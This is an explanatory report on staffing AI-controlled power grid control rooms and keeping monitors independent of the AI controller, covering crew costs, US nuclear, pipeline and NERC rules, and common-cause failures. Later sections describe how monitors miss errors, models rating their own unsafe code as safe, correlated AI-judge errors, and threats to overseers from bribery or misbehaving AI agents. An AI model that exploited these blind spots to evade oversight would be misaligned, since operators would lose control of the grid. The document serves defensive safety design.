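A year has 8,760 hours, and an employee on a 40-hour week has 2,080 paid ones. Suppose that 200 of those go on leave and public holidays, 60 on sickness and 120 on training. That leaves 1,700 hours on watch, so the number of employees who can keep P positions filled is

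N = P × 8,760 / 1,700

or about 5.2 for one position and 10.3 for two.

The training allowance is modest. NERC's *Operating Personnel Training* standard (2005), since replaced, required at least five days a year of emergency drills on top of an operator's other training. Operators would have more to learn with an AI controller.

The figure of 5.2 also assumes that nobody takes a break during a shift and that handovers take no time. Suppose instead that each person gets 90 minutes of relief in a 12-hour shift, that shifts overlap by half an hour at each handover, and that a tenth of the posts are usually vacant.

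| | Hours to cover per position | Employees for one position | Employees for two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair filled at all times | 8,760 | 5.2 | 10.3 |
| With relief breaks | 9,855 | 5.8 | 11.6 |
| With relief breaks and handover overlap | 10,220 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Posts to budget for, with a tenth vacant | 10,220 | 6.7 | 13.4 |

Trainees count as vacancies here, because they draw a salary for months before they can take a desk alone.

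A company needs fewer people if each works longer hours. At 54 hours a week, one of the limits on average hours at US nuclear plants, 3.1 people would cover the 168 hours in a week. Workers at one plant in the Midwest logged more than 50,000 hours of overtime in a year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Managing Nuclear Worker Fatigue*. If each employee works 1,700 hours a year, that overtime equals the work of 29 more employees.

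Power dispatchers in the United States earned a median of $51.31 an hour in 2025, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) explains that such figures leave out overtime, shift premiums and benefits. In an older table from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, utilities pay $29.24 in benefits for every $48.42 in wages. At that ratio an hour of a dispatcher's work costs about $82.30. The benefits already include paid leave, so the right multiplier is the hours each person actually works, 1,700 on watch plus 120 in training:

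6.0 × 1,820 × $82.30 ≈ $900,000 a year

for one position, or $1.8 million for two. With the average benefits in private industry, where wages made up 70.1 percent of labour costs in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), one position comes to about $800,000. A large regional grid operator would barely notice either sum. A town utility with one operator on shift would roughly double its control-room payroll by adding a second chair.

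### The jobs on a shift

No US standard prescribes the jobs in a control room where an AI issues commands. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight does not arise incidentally, and that an organisation has to name the overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. For a grid, a workable set of jobs might look like this:

| Job | What the person follows | What the person must be free to do |
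|---|---|---|
| System operator | Flows, voltages, alarms, crews in the field | Take any function back from the AI, switch equipment and cut off customers without asking first |
| AI watcher | The AI's inputs, commands, rejected commands and software version | Pause the AI or tighten its limits |
| Shift supervisor | The workload and alertness of the people on shift | Move staff between desks, call in more, and agree with the operator when the AI may resume |
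| On-call model engineer | Logs and model behaviour, when the shift calls | Return the AI to an earlier version with the supervisor's agreement |
| On-call protection engineer | Relay settings and fault records | Change relay settings or the AI's fixed limits after a second engineer has checked them |

Under this division, one person can stop or restrict the AI, but restoring any of its freedom takes two. An unnecessary stop usually costs some money and adds work, while a mistaken restart can repeat the original danger. The watcher should still speak to the operator before pausing the AI in the middle of a switching sequence.

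The operator and the watcher need different knowledge because some errors show up only in the grid and others only in the software. Suppose the data feed from a group of solar farms freezes at 400 megawatts late one afternoon. The AI keeps its batteries idle because its plan for the evening still includes that power. The operator sees normal frequency and no overloaded lines, but a watcher who knows that the reading normally changes every few seconds will notice that it has been flat for ten minutes. On another day, every input may be correct, but the AI may propose sending more power through a line just after a crew has parked a crane beside it. The operator would know about the crane from the crew's call, but it wouldn't appear in the model's data.

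Gaube and colleagues make the same division in general terms. Developers can check a system's technical behaviour against benchmarks, while experts in the work itself judge whether its output makes sense. The watcher also needs the authority to pause the AI, because a data scientist who spots the frozen feed at three in the morning is of limited use without it. Two system operators with the same training and the same screen are likely to miss the same things, although pairing them would be simpler.

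Keeping engineers on call costs less than putting them on shift, but the utility still needs enough of them to rotate. If each is on call one week in six, the utility needs six model engineers and six protection engineers, most of whom will also have ordinary day jobs. Berio (2026), in *America's Energy Workforce Crisis*, argues that the number of US power engineers must double, so a small utility may struggle to find them. An engineer woken at home may also need an hour to understand the problem, and the shift has to manage without the AI until then.

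Fatigue rules tend to overlook these engineers. The limits on working hours at US nuclear plants cover people with hands-on jobs, such as operators and maintenance staff. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers*, the regulator left engineers out because a second engineer checks each calculation and a third person approves it. That reasoning doesn't apply to an engineer who changes a live model over the telephone at night. A utility would have to apply the limits to its on-call staff or require the second check at any hour.

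### How air traffic control divides the work

In air traffic control, different people watch the traffic and the controllers' workload. In a US radar centre, one controller talks to the aircraft in a block of airspace and keeps them apart, often with a colleague who coordinates with neighbouring blocks. A supervisor, who normally handles no aircraft, monitors how busy each position is, splits a block when traffic builds up, merges two when it thins out, and arranges relief. If no supervisor is available, a qualified controller does the job as controller-in-charge.

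A person working alone has no one to share the watch with. Shortly after midnight on 23 March 2011, two airliners landed at Reagan National Airport in Washington without help from the tower. The only controller on duty, a supervisor working a fourth consecutive night, had fallen asleep. Within weeks, the Federal Aviation Administration added a second controller to the overnight shift at more than two dozen facilities that had previously had only one.

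A grid control room would have a milder form of this problem if its shift supervisor also monitored the AI. During a disturbance, the supervisor would be studying the model's inputs when someone needed to notice that the operator was overwhelmed.

### What US rules fix and what companies decide

Nobody wrote the existing staffing rules with AI controllers in mind, but they show how differently regulators have treated similar rooms.

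For the high-voltage grid, NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires a certified system operator at every real-time position that involves reliability-related tasks. An uncertified person may do these tasks only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who remains ultimately responsible for them. Utilities must keep schedules or logs that show who worked at each position. NERC runs four certification exams and requires continuing education every three years.

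NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* adds a systematic training programme. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, accepted an earlier version in 2010. According to FERC's summary, that version required companies to verify that each operator could do each assigned task and to give every operator emergency training. FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014) brought a new category into the rules, "operations support personnel", which covers people who coordinate outages or study the grid's limits for the control room. An engineer who only maintains an AI model would probably fall outside this category.

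The certification standard does not set crew size, shift length or a limit on hours. It is also unclear whether a person watching the AI would need a certificate. Pausing a controller that balances the grid looks like a reliability-related task. If it is, an uncertified data scientist could do it only with a certified operator supervising at the same desk. That arrangement would be sensible even if the standard did not require it.

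The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set minimum crews for nuclear plants in 1983, in a rule it traces to the accident at Three Mile Island four years earlier. The rule, as published in the US government's online regulations (eCFR), requires two senior operators and two operators on each shift for a single running reactor. A senior operator must always be in the control room, and another licensed person must always be at the controls. By the arithmetic above, staffing a crew of four around the clock takes at least 20 employees.

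Even a precise rule works only if somebody notices when the crew breaks it. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) describes a plant where the last senior operator left the control room to look at some equipment. The remaining operators did not realise they had no senior operator until a colleague telephoned to speak to one. At the H. B. Robinson plant in April 1994, every licensed operator left the controls for 5 to 10 seconds at full power. A technical adviser without an operator's licence saw this and called one back, which slightly strengthens the case for having someone in the room whose job differs from the operators'.

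A separate rule, eCFR's *Work hours*, limits nuclear operators to 16 hours of work in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days. They must normally have 10 hours off between shifts and a 34-hour break in every nine days. Operators on 12-hour shifts also need an average of two and a half days off a week. This leaves an average of 54 working hours a week, the same as the rule's alternative limit on average hours. Plants may relax the days-off requirement during the first 60 days of an outage.

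The hour limits have exceptions, too. The NRC offered exemptions during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the Palisades plant got one for March and April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plant Workers Get Overtime Exemption for Two Months* (2026). In June the NRC (2026) proposed replacing many of its detailed security and fitness-for-duty requirements with performance-based ones. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the proposal keeps minimum protection against fatigue but allows more flexibility when outside conditions force staff to stay on site.

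Pipelines are the closest match to a grid, since their controllers also run a spread-out network through SCADA. eCFR's *Control room management*, which covers pipelines for oil and other hazardous liquids, requires a company to define what a controller may decide in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions, and who may "direct or supersede the specific technical actions of controllers". Schedules must leave time for eight hours of continuous sleep. The company must also record handovers and check once a year that controllers have enough time to analyse and react to their alarms. Gas pipelines have a similar rule, but some smaller gas systems need to meet only its fatigue and compliance parts, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas, the state's pipeline regulator.

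| Rule | What it fixes | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| NERC certification and training | A certified operator at each real-time position; a systematic training programme | Number of positions, shift length, maximum hours |
| Nuclear crews | Minimum licensed crew; someone always at the controls | Staff above the minimum |
| Nuclear work hours | Maximum hours, minimum rest and days off | Shift pattern within those limits |
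| Pipeline control rooms | Time for eight hours' sleep, handover records, yearly workload check | Crew size, maximum hours, who holds which authority |

Suppose a utility used AI to merge six desks into one. The utility would meet the certification standard if the person at the remaining desk had the right certificate. A rule like the one for pipelines would at least require the utility to show every year that this person had time to respond. Neither would require a second person to watch the AI.

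### Nights, long shifts and handovers

The best-known figures on shift work come mostly from injuries and accidents in industry, so they apply only loosely to errors at a control desk. Simon Folkard and Philip Tucker pooled earlier studies in *Shift work, safety and productivity* (2003) and found that the risk of an incident was about 18 percent higher on afternoon shifts and 30 percent higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. The risk also rose over successive nights and was about 36 percent higher on the fourth night than on the first. Folkard and Michael Lombardi (2006) later estimated that the risk was about 27 percent higher on 12-hour shifts than on 8-hour shifts.

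These results suggest that a legal roster can still be a poor one. The nuclear limits allow six 12-hour nights in a row, well past the point where Folkard and Tucker found a marked increase in risk. A utility that wants the people monitoring its AI to be alert would do better to schedule no more than two or three nights in a row.

Longer shifts reduce the number of handovers, from 1,095 a year with three shifts a day to 730 with two, which matters if information gets lost at each one. A relief break is also a short handover and needs a short record. In 2003, a MISO analyst went to lunch after leaving the state estimator's timer switched off, and nobody took over the task of switching it back on.

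Medicine has the clearest evidence that better handovers prevent harm. Amy Starmer and colleagues (2014) taught junior doctors at nine children's hospitals a standard method for spoken and written handovers. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries from 4.7 to 3.3, while the time spent on each handover hardly changed. The study compared results before and after the training, without a control group, so other improvements at the hospitals may account for part of the drop.

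For an AI-run grid, the equivalent record would list the functions the AI currently controls, its plans for the next few hours, any limits somebody has changed, and any of its commands that the operators or the assurance program rejected. Under the nuclear rule, plants may leave handover time out of an employee's counted hours, so a careful handover does not use up the weekly allowance. The exemption covers only the transfer itself, so time spent staying on for a late colleague still counts.

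### Whether AI will shrink the crew

A desk staffed around the clock needs about six employees, whether the person sitting there is busy or idle. AI already saves staff time on outage requests in California and on alarms in Shenzhen. In office work, this might lead to smaller crews, because half as many requests can require half as many reviewers. But a utility can cut the six jobs at a 24-hour desk only by closing the desk, and if it then opens another for a person to watch the AI, it needs as many employees as before.

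The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires at least seven licensed operators per shift for two running reactors with separate control rooms, but only five if the reactors share a control room. In its guidance on requests for smaller crews, the NRC expects automation to change the roles and size of crews, and it requires the company to justify the lower number.

NuScale, an American designer of small reactors, used simulator trials to win NRC approval in 2021 for three licensed operators to run up to 12 reactor modules from one room.

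A 2026 rule for new reactors replaces the fixed table with a staffing plan that the NRC must approve. Under eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, a company whose design depends on operators to limit an accident must justify its staffing numbers with human-factors analysis. A design that can get through an accident without operators' help still needs enough of them to monitor the reactors continually. In both cases, the shift must have engineering expertise available for situations that its procedures do not cover, and operators must be able to shut the reactor down from where they are. Once the NRC approves the plan, the company must follow it, according to eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*.

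The same rule lets a reactor adjust its output to changing demand on the grid if an operator, an automatic control system or a protection system can immediately block an unsafe request. So if an AI dispatcher sent a new reactor a request for a dangerous change in output, software at the plant could block the request without human involvement.

NuScale's argument for a small crew does not transfer easily to a grid. Its modules are designed to reach a safe state by shutting down and cooling themselves without operators, but shutting down a grid causes a blackout. A utility asking for fewer operators would have to show that its fallback controller can keep the lights on until more people arrive. It could test this fairly in a simulator by switching off the AI at a bad moment.

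Research on robots and drones offers a way to estimate how many automated systems one person can supervise. If a system can run alone for a time NT before it needs attention, and each intervention takes a time IT, the upper limit is roughly

n = NT / IT + 1

Suppose several local networks each have an AI controller that needs 10 minutes of an operator's attention after every 50 minutes of running alone. By the formula, one operator could supervise six networks, but would be busy all the time. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 highly automated missiles in a simulation. Performance and awareness dropped significantly at 16, and they suggested that people begin to do markedly worse once they are busy about 70 percent of the time. By that measure, one operator could supervise at most four networks, which would take 40 minutes of each hour.

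The formula works only if the networks need help at different times. In a storm, all four may need it at once, and the fourth would wait half an hour, while an overloaded line might fail after 10 minutes. Utilities therefore need enough staff for several networks to need help at once, or a way to call people in quickly. The experiment also used simulated missiles, which makes it a weak guide to the right number for a grid, so a utility would have to repeat it with its own operators and AI.

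More staff may be hard to find. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 11,600 power dispatchers in the United States in its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*, but only 9,040 around 2023. Most of this 22 percent fall happened before today's AI reached control rooms. The counts are only a rough guide to the supply of certified operators, because they include dispatchers on local networks who do not need NERC's certificate. However, median pay rose only slightly faster than consumer prices, from $70,700 in 2011 to $106,730 in 2025, which does not suggest an acute shortage.

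But demand for these people could rise quickly. If 200 control rooms each added one AI watcher around the clock, they would need about 1,200 people, or 13 percent of the occupation. The existing job is also getting harder. According to the American Public Power Association, John Moura of NERC said in 2026 that operators were having to work at a scale and pace nobody had designed for.

The most likely people to monitor the AI are the operators whose desks it takes over. They already know the grid, but they would have to learn how the model fails, which none of the competencies in NERC's certification standard covers.

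## How a monitor can be kept independent of the system it watches

The people who supervise an AI controller see the grid through meters, data links and programs, and the controller usually depends on many of the same ones. A single fault can therefore cause the controller to make a mistake and prevent its supervisors from noticing, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A monitor is independent to the extent that it still gives correct warnings after the controller, or something the controller depends on, has failed.

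### The monitor that NERC already requires

NERC has made one small part of this idea binding. After FirstEnergy's alarms froze unnoticed in 2003, an industry task force recommended that operators get a warning whenever their alarms stop working. TOP-010-1(i) now requires this of companies that operate high-voltage lines or balance supply and demand, and IRO-018-1(i) requires it of reliability coordinators. Both standards require an "alarm process monitor" that notifies operators when the program that raises alarms has failed. FERC (2026) lists IRO-018-1(i) as mandatory and estimates that its paperwork takes each of the 12 reliability coordinators in the United States 34 hours a year.

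An early draft of the NERC standard called for an "independent" alarm process monitor, and companies asked whether this meant the monitor had to be separate from the energy management system. According to NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2015), the drafters removed the word and replied that the system could do the monitoring. They still required that the monitor keep running if the alarm program stalls, a condition that also appears in NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020).

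Some grid operators opposed even this. NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2016) records that PJM, which runs a large grid in the eastern United States, thought its tools were already adequate, while the Texas and Ontario operators wanted NERC to check such tools when it certifies a company. The drafters answered that certification alone would not keep the tools working. Hydro-Québec asked what would happen if an IT fault brought down the SCADA system, and the drafters replied that operators must learn of an alarm failure whatever its cause. That reply seems to conflict with allowing the monitor to run inside the EMS, where it may keep working if the alarm program stalls but will stop if the EMS computers lose power. A careful utility would therefore run at least one alarm monitor on a separate machine.

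The usual design pairs a heartbeat with a watchdog. The heartbeat is a short signal that the alarm program sends at regular intervals, say every 10 seconds. The watchdog is a timer that restarts its countdown at each heartbeat. If an engineer sets it to 30 seconds, it reaches zero after three missed heartbeats and sends a warning by a route that does not depend on the alarm program.

A heartbeat is more useful when it depends on finished work. In 2003 FirstEnergy's IT staff saw every expected process running while the alarms stayed frozen, so a signal showing only that the program was running would not have helped. Instead, the system could, for example, pass a test reading through the whole chain once a minute, and the watchdog would restart its countdown only when the resulting test alarm reached the operator's screen.

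A heartbeat check detects only when a program stops sending signals. If an engineer enters a line's limit as 900 megawatts when it should be 600, the alarm program will still check every reading and send every heartbeat on time, but it won't raise an alarm when the flow passes 700. An AI controller working from a wrong forecast can also send its heartbeats on time.

To catch false reports, somebody has to check their content. The two standards also require procedures for judging the quality of data and of the calculations based on them. NERC's examples of suspect data include readings outside a set range, readings that have not changed for too long, and values entered by hand. For calculations, a company can check whether the state estimator reached a solution and how far that solution differs from the measurements. NERC's *Revisions to the Violation Risk Factors* (2016) raised the risk rating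 of the data-quality requirement from medium to high on FERC's orders, while the rating for the alarm monitor stayed at medium.

### What a controller and its monitor can share

| What they share | Failure that sharing allows | Practical separation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A meter that reads low misleads both the AI and the operator about a line's load | A second meter, with its own instrument transformer, on the most important lines |
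| Communications | A broken link leaves both with old readings | A second route, such as radio or another company's fibre |
| Computers and power supply | One crash or one flat battery stops both | A separate computer in another room, with its own battery |
| Software and model family | The same programming error or blind spot leads both to accept a bad command | A simpler program, written by another team and based on circuit laws |
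| Credentials | One account can change both the controller's settings and the monitor's alarms and logs | Separate accounts and administrators, and no account on the monitor for the AI |
| Management | The manager who answers for the AI's savings also decides whether to report its errors | A monitoring team that reports to someone else |

Diagrams can make a monitor look more independent than it is. A utility may lease data links from two telephone companies whose cables run through the same trench. Two sets of sensors may get their time from the same satellite clock. In 2024, a control room lost its whole system because such a clock was set incorrectly.

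An engineer can find some of what the monitor shares with the AI by tracing each of the monitor's inputs back to a physical source. The utility can find more with a test on a quiet day. It hands control back to its operators, disconnects the AI's server, network link and power feed one at a time, and checks after each step that the monitor still works and that its stop command still gets through.

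### Readings that agree and are still wrong

The state estimator is the control room's main defence against a false reading. After the fit, it calculates how far each reading lies from its fitted value and compares that gap, the residual, with the usual size of such gaps:

rᵢ = |zᵢ − hᵢ(x̂)| / σ(rᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the reading, x̂ is the estimated state, hᵢ(x̂) is the reading expected in that state, and σ(rᵢ) is the residual's standard deviation when the meter is working correctly. Engineers commonly treat a result above 3 as a sign of bad data.

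Suppose one line brings 300 megawatts into a substation and two lines carry it away, 180 on one and 120 on the other. Each line's meter has a typical error of 3 megawatts. If the meter on the 120-megawatt line fails and reads 90, the readings show 300 megawatts entering and only 270 leaving. The best fit spreads the gap of 30 equally, so each reading has a residual of 10 megawatts from its fitted value. Dividing that by the residual's normal spread, 3/√3 or about 1.7 megawatts, gives all three readings a score of about 5.8. The test therefore detects an error but cannot identify the faulty meter. Identifying it would take more measurements, for instance from the far ends of the lines.

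Now suppose all three meters work, but they share a voltage transformer that reads 5 percent low. Power is calculated from voltage and current, so the meters show 285, 171 and 114 megawatts. These readings still add up, so every residual is zero. If the incoming line has a limit of 290 megawatts, it is overloaded, because it is actually carrying 300, and neither the operator nor the AI controller has any sign of it.

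The test also can't detect a bad reading from a meter that is the only source of data for some part of the grid. The estimator has nothing to compare that reading with, so it fits the reading exactly. Residuals also depend on the estimator's model of the network, so correct readings can look wrong if the model still includes a line that is out of service, as MISO's did in 2003.

Residuals measure only whether readings agree, so an estimate can pass every residual test and still be wrong. If the controller and the monitor both start from that estimate, they share its error. The monitor therefore needs some evidence that did not come through the estimator.

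### Evidence from outside the controller's data

Phasor measurement units are sensors that record voltage and current, typically 30 or 60 times a second, and stamp each measurement with satellite time, so engineers can compare readings taken at the same instant in distant substations. A unit with its own voltage transformer would have exposed the 5 percent error in the example. But utilities often connect these units to the instrument transformers that already serve SCADA, because new ones on a high-voltage line are expensive. The two systems then have separate electronics and data links but still share the transformers, which are the first component in the chain.

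A grid needs such units at only some of its substations. Each one measures the voltage at its own substation and the current in the lines that leave it, and a program can use these measurements to calculate the voltage at the far ends of the lines. Baldwin and colleagues calculated in 1993 that units at a quarter to a third of the nodes in a network were enough to determine its whole state. For a network with 505 substations, the number in Hangzhou's, that would mean roughly 125 to 170 units. A utility that could not afford so many might start with the lines whose failure would do the most damage.

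A frequency meter plugged into a wall socket is a much cheaper independent check. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, so the meter's reading should closely match the value that the AI controller receives. The socket must be on the ordinary supply, because many backup power units generate their own frequency. The meter can't reveal an overloaded line, since frequency can be normal even when a line carries twice its limit.

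One-way data links protect the monitor's records. A typical link has a light source on one side and only a light detector on the other, so nothing can travel back. A utility can use it to copy every input and command of the AI controller to a separate log that the controller cannot change, and can use the same kind of link for trusted backups. The sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so messages need serial numbers that reveal gaps. A stop command cannot travel back through the link, so it needs its own path to the equipment.

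A monitor can get evidence by telephone from people with other instruments. In 2003, power station staff who called FirstEnergy gave it correct information while its screens were wrong. A field crew can look at a breaker's contacts or clamp a portable meter around a cable. These checks are better than reading the panel beside the equipment, which may show the same faulty signal as the control room. But a crew may need an hour to get there, so its report is more useful for settling a doubt than for stopping a fast error.

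FirstEnergy's operators received this independent evidence and dismissed it. A utility should therefore decide beforehand what to do when two sources disagree. It might rule that if the power flow measured by a separate sensor differs from the AI's input by more than 5 percent for 30 seconds, the AI stops making changes to that part of the grid and the operator calls the substation.

A lower threshold for flagging a disagreement between two meters catches smaller errors but causes more false alarms. Suppose the utility compares 200 pairs of meters, and each meter's error has a standard deviation of 1 percent. The difference between two meters then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 percent. A threshold of 2 percent would flag about 30 working pairs at any moment, and operators would soon ignore the alerts. A threshold of 5 percent would rarely flag a working pair, but it would usually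 miss an error of 3 percent.

### The cost of a shared failure

Suppose an AI controller has a 0.001 chance of failing dangerously on any given day, and its monitor has a 0.01 chance of missing a dangerous failure. If the two are independent, the chance of an undetected dangerous failure on any given day is 0.001 × 0.01, or 0.00001, which is about one every 274 years.

Now suppose that some share of controller failures, β, also disables the monitor. The chance that both fail becomes

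P = p(controller) × [β + (1 − β) × p(monitor)]

With a β of 10 percent, this is 0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 0.00011, which is about eleven times higher and shortens the expected interval to about 25 years.

| Arrangement | Chance per day that both fail | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent monitor | 0.00001 | 274 years |
| 10 percent of controller failures also disable the monitor | 0.00011 | 25 years |
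| The same, with a monitor that misses ten times less | 0.00010 | 27 years |
| The original monitor, with sharing cut to 1 percent | 0.00002 | 138 years |

Making the monitor ten times better adds only two years to the interval, because most of the remaining danger comes from the shared failures. Reducing the shared failures adds more than a century. A utility with money for one improvement should usually spend it on a separate data source rather than a more sophisticated monitor.

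Nobody knows β, the fraction of failures that the controller and its monitor share, for an AI controller on a grid. If the controller failed once in a thousand days, a utility would wait decades to see enough failures to estimate it. Engineers in other industries estimate β with checklists. Under the functional-safety standard IEC 61508, they score a system on separation, different designs and staff training, then convert the total into a β that is usually between 0.5 and 10 percent. Those values describe duplicate hardware such as sensors and control units. A learned model and a monitor that reads the same data could easily have a higher β.

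### Separation in chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Chemical plants and refineries have long had one system to run the process and another to shut it down. IEC 61511, the international standard for these safety systems, calls for enough separation between the two that a failure of the control system does not compromise the shutdown system. If one device serves both, and its failure would create a danger and also disable the protection against it, the company has to show by analysis that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard also doesn't let a company claim that a protective function in the ordinary control system reduces a risk by more than a factor of ten, however good that system's record is.

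Nuclear rules go further. The NRC's general design criteria allow the control and protection systems to share a component only if the protection system still meets all its requirements after that component fails. For example, a reactor might measure pressure through four channels and shut down when any two show a dangerous value. If the control system also uses one of the four and that channel fails, the control system may push the reactor towards danger while the protection system has only three working channels. Even if one of those three also fails, the remaining two can still shut the reactor down.

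Four duplicate channels do not help if they all run the same faulty program. Under a policy dating from 1993, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore asks applicants to analyse what would happen if a software fault disabled the digital protection system, and to provide a different means of protection where the analysis shows one is needed. The main control room also needs displays and manual controls for critical safety functions that do not depend on that system.

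Having operators watch an AI controller only through the same EMS would fall well short of both approaches, although it could satisfy NERC's alarm standard. Grid engineers already build more independence than this into line protection. Many utilities protect an important high-voltage line with two relays of different makes or types, often with separate batteries and trip coils, so that one design error or dead battery does not leave the line unprotected.

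The comparison is limited because a grid cannot simply shut down to be safe. Pausing its AI controller shifts work to the operators or to a fallback, and frequent false pauses would exhaust the staff and reduce their trust in the monitor.

Voting can reduce false pauses. Suppose each monitor misses a dangerous command with a probability of 0.01 and wrongly pauses the AI once a month. If either of two monitors can pause it, the chance of a miss falls to 0.0001, but there are two false pauses a month. If both must agree, false pauses almost disappear, but the chance of a miss rises to about 0.02. If any two of three monitors can pause it, the chance of a miss is about 0.0003 and false pauses are still rare. These figures assume that the monitors fail independently, which is in doubt when the monitors are AI systems.

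### A second AI as the monitor

An AI monitor could read every command on every shift without getting tired. The main evidence on whether it would catch another AI's mistakes comes from language models that answer questions or review code, and none of the experiments below involved a grid.

A utility should avoid having a model check its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten language models rate code and computer actions for correctness or risk. The models rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in the conversation as something they had just done than when the same action appeared in a new conversation. In one setting, this made a model five times more likely to approve unsafe code. Letting the model reason at greater length did not reliably help. A utility that uses a language model to review commands should therefore start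 a separate session for each review. It should also test the reviewer on commands the system has produced, because Khullar and colleagues found that tests on fixed examples from elsewhere made self-monitoring look better than it was.

Using a different model removes this bias but leaves the errors that models have in common. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave true and false claims to 15 models from five families and recorded how often two models accepted the same false claim. They write the chance of this as

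P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates of the two models and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In one comparison, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another way of reading the models' answers it rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Pairs of models differed from each other far more than that, from 0.5 to 29 percent. In this experiment, a utility would have gained more from picking an accurate monitor than from picking one made by another company.

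That advice may not hold for a grid controller, because the models in the experiment made errors often. When errors are rare, even a small correlation between the failures of the controller and the monitor can make an undetected failure much more likely. In the example with a β of 10 percent, a correlation of only about 0.03 makes one eleven times more likely.

Adding more AI monitors brings less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel of k models is worth is roughly

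n = k / [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

The nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1 percent of the time, and the panel did no better than its best member. The questions were partly matters of interpretation, on which people also disagree, so results might be better for a question with a definite physical answer.

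Panels of AI judges can be useful even when their errors are correlated. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, 21 versions of AI judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding another version of the same model. On present evidence, mixing families helps somewhat but leaves monitors far from independent.

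A model's agreement with its monitor is also poor evidence that either is right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models acting as judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) argues mathematically that, without further assumptions, nobody can identify an error that all the evaluators share from their scores alone.

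Gorbett and colleagues found a partial solution to this. They gave each model a claim and its opposite, only one of which could be true. A model that accepts both has made a mistake, and if two models each accept both, they share a mistake. A utility could ask its AI systems whether a command would keep a line within its limit and, separately, whether it would overload the line. The test doesn't require knowing the right answer. It misses errors where both models consistently choose the wrong claim, and it caught from 5 to 78 percent of the shared errors, depending on the setup.

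A monitor's independence is easier to test on a grid than in most uses of AI, because a meter can show the right answer minutes later. If the AI controller and its monitor both predict that a command will put 500 megawatts on a line, and a separate sensor shows 620, the utility knows that both were wrong. Several months of such comparisons would let the utility estimate how often the two fail together in ordinary conditions, but storms and other rare events would provide too few cases for a reliable estimate.

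A language model used as a monitor may share few internal weaknesses with an agent trained by reinforcement learning, like the one in Xinchang, because the two kinds of AI differ so much. But if engineers train the agent and test the monitor on the same grid simulator, any error in the simulator, such as a line rating that is too high, will affect both.

Monitoring may also become harder in future. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the most capable AI systems are becoming harder to oversee.

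This suggests giving an AI monitor tasks where a miss is tolerable, such as searching a month of logs for odd patterns or suggesting which commands a person should look at first. A program that calculates power flows from circuit laws is a better choice for deciding whether to block a dangerous command. It can also be wrong, but if it has its own data, it is less likely to be wrong for the same reason as a learned controller.

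### Pressure on the people who watch

A human monitor can also lose their independence. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Ditz, Lazar and colleagues at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and several research institutions argue that a utility or hospital that relies on human overseers gives attackers a new target. They analysed oversight as a security engineer would analyse a computer system, listing its entry points, what it needs to protect and what could go wrong.

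The threats that Ditz and colleagues describe correspond to the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out. Threatening or blackmailing overseers takes away their self-control, and so does stealing their login details, since someone else then acts in their name. Bribery changes an overseer's intentions. False or missing information removes the knowledge needed to recognise a risk, and an attack on the network can remove the power to intervene. Ditz and colleagues include misbehaving AI agents among the possible sources of these threats. Their paper analyses an abstract system and has no data on how often the threats occur.

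They recommend encryption, monitoring for intruders, and regular tests by an independent team. For the overseers, they propose training to recognise manipulation, a set procedure for reporting threats, secure channels for whistleblowers, and rules that define conflicts of interest and require people to disclose them. A control room could also have operators hang up on any caller who asks them to restart the AI or loosen a limit, then call back on a number from the utility's own directory.

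Monitors probably face ordinary pressure at work more often than bribery. Suppose a utility has promised its regulator savings from the AI controller, and the manager of that project also supervises the person who monitors it. Each pause of the controller costs money and shows up in the manager's monthly figures. A few questions about unnecessary pauses may be enough to make the monitor ignore a problem, even without an order. A supplier that monitors its own product under contract has a similar conflict, because every fault it reports may lose it a sale.

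The usual way to keep a monitor independent is a separate reporting line. The NRC's quality-assurance rules for nuclear plants require the people who check the work to report to a level of management that gives them enough independence from cost and schedule. For a grid, the monitor could report to the head of system operations or to a safety department, and the project manager would have no say in the monitor's pay, roster or promotion. The project team would still receive every report, since its engineers have to correct the faults.

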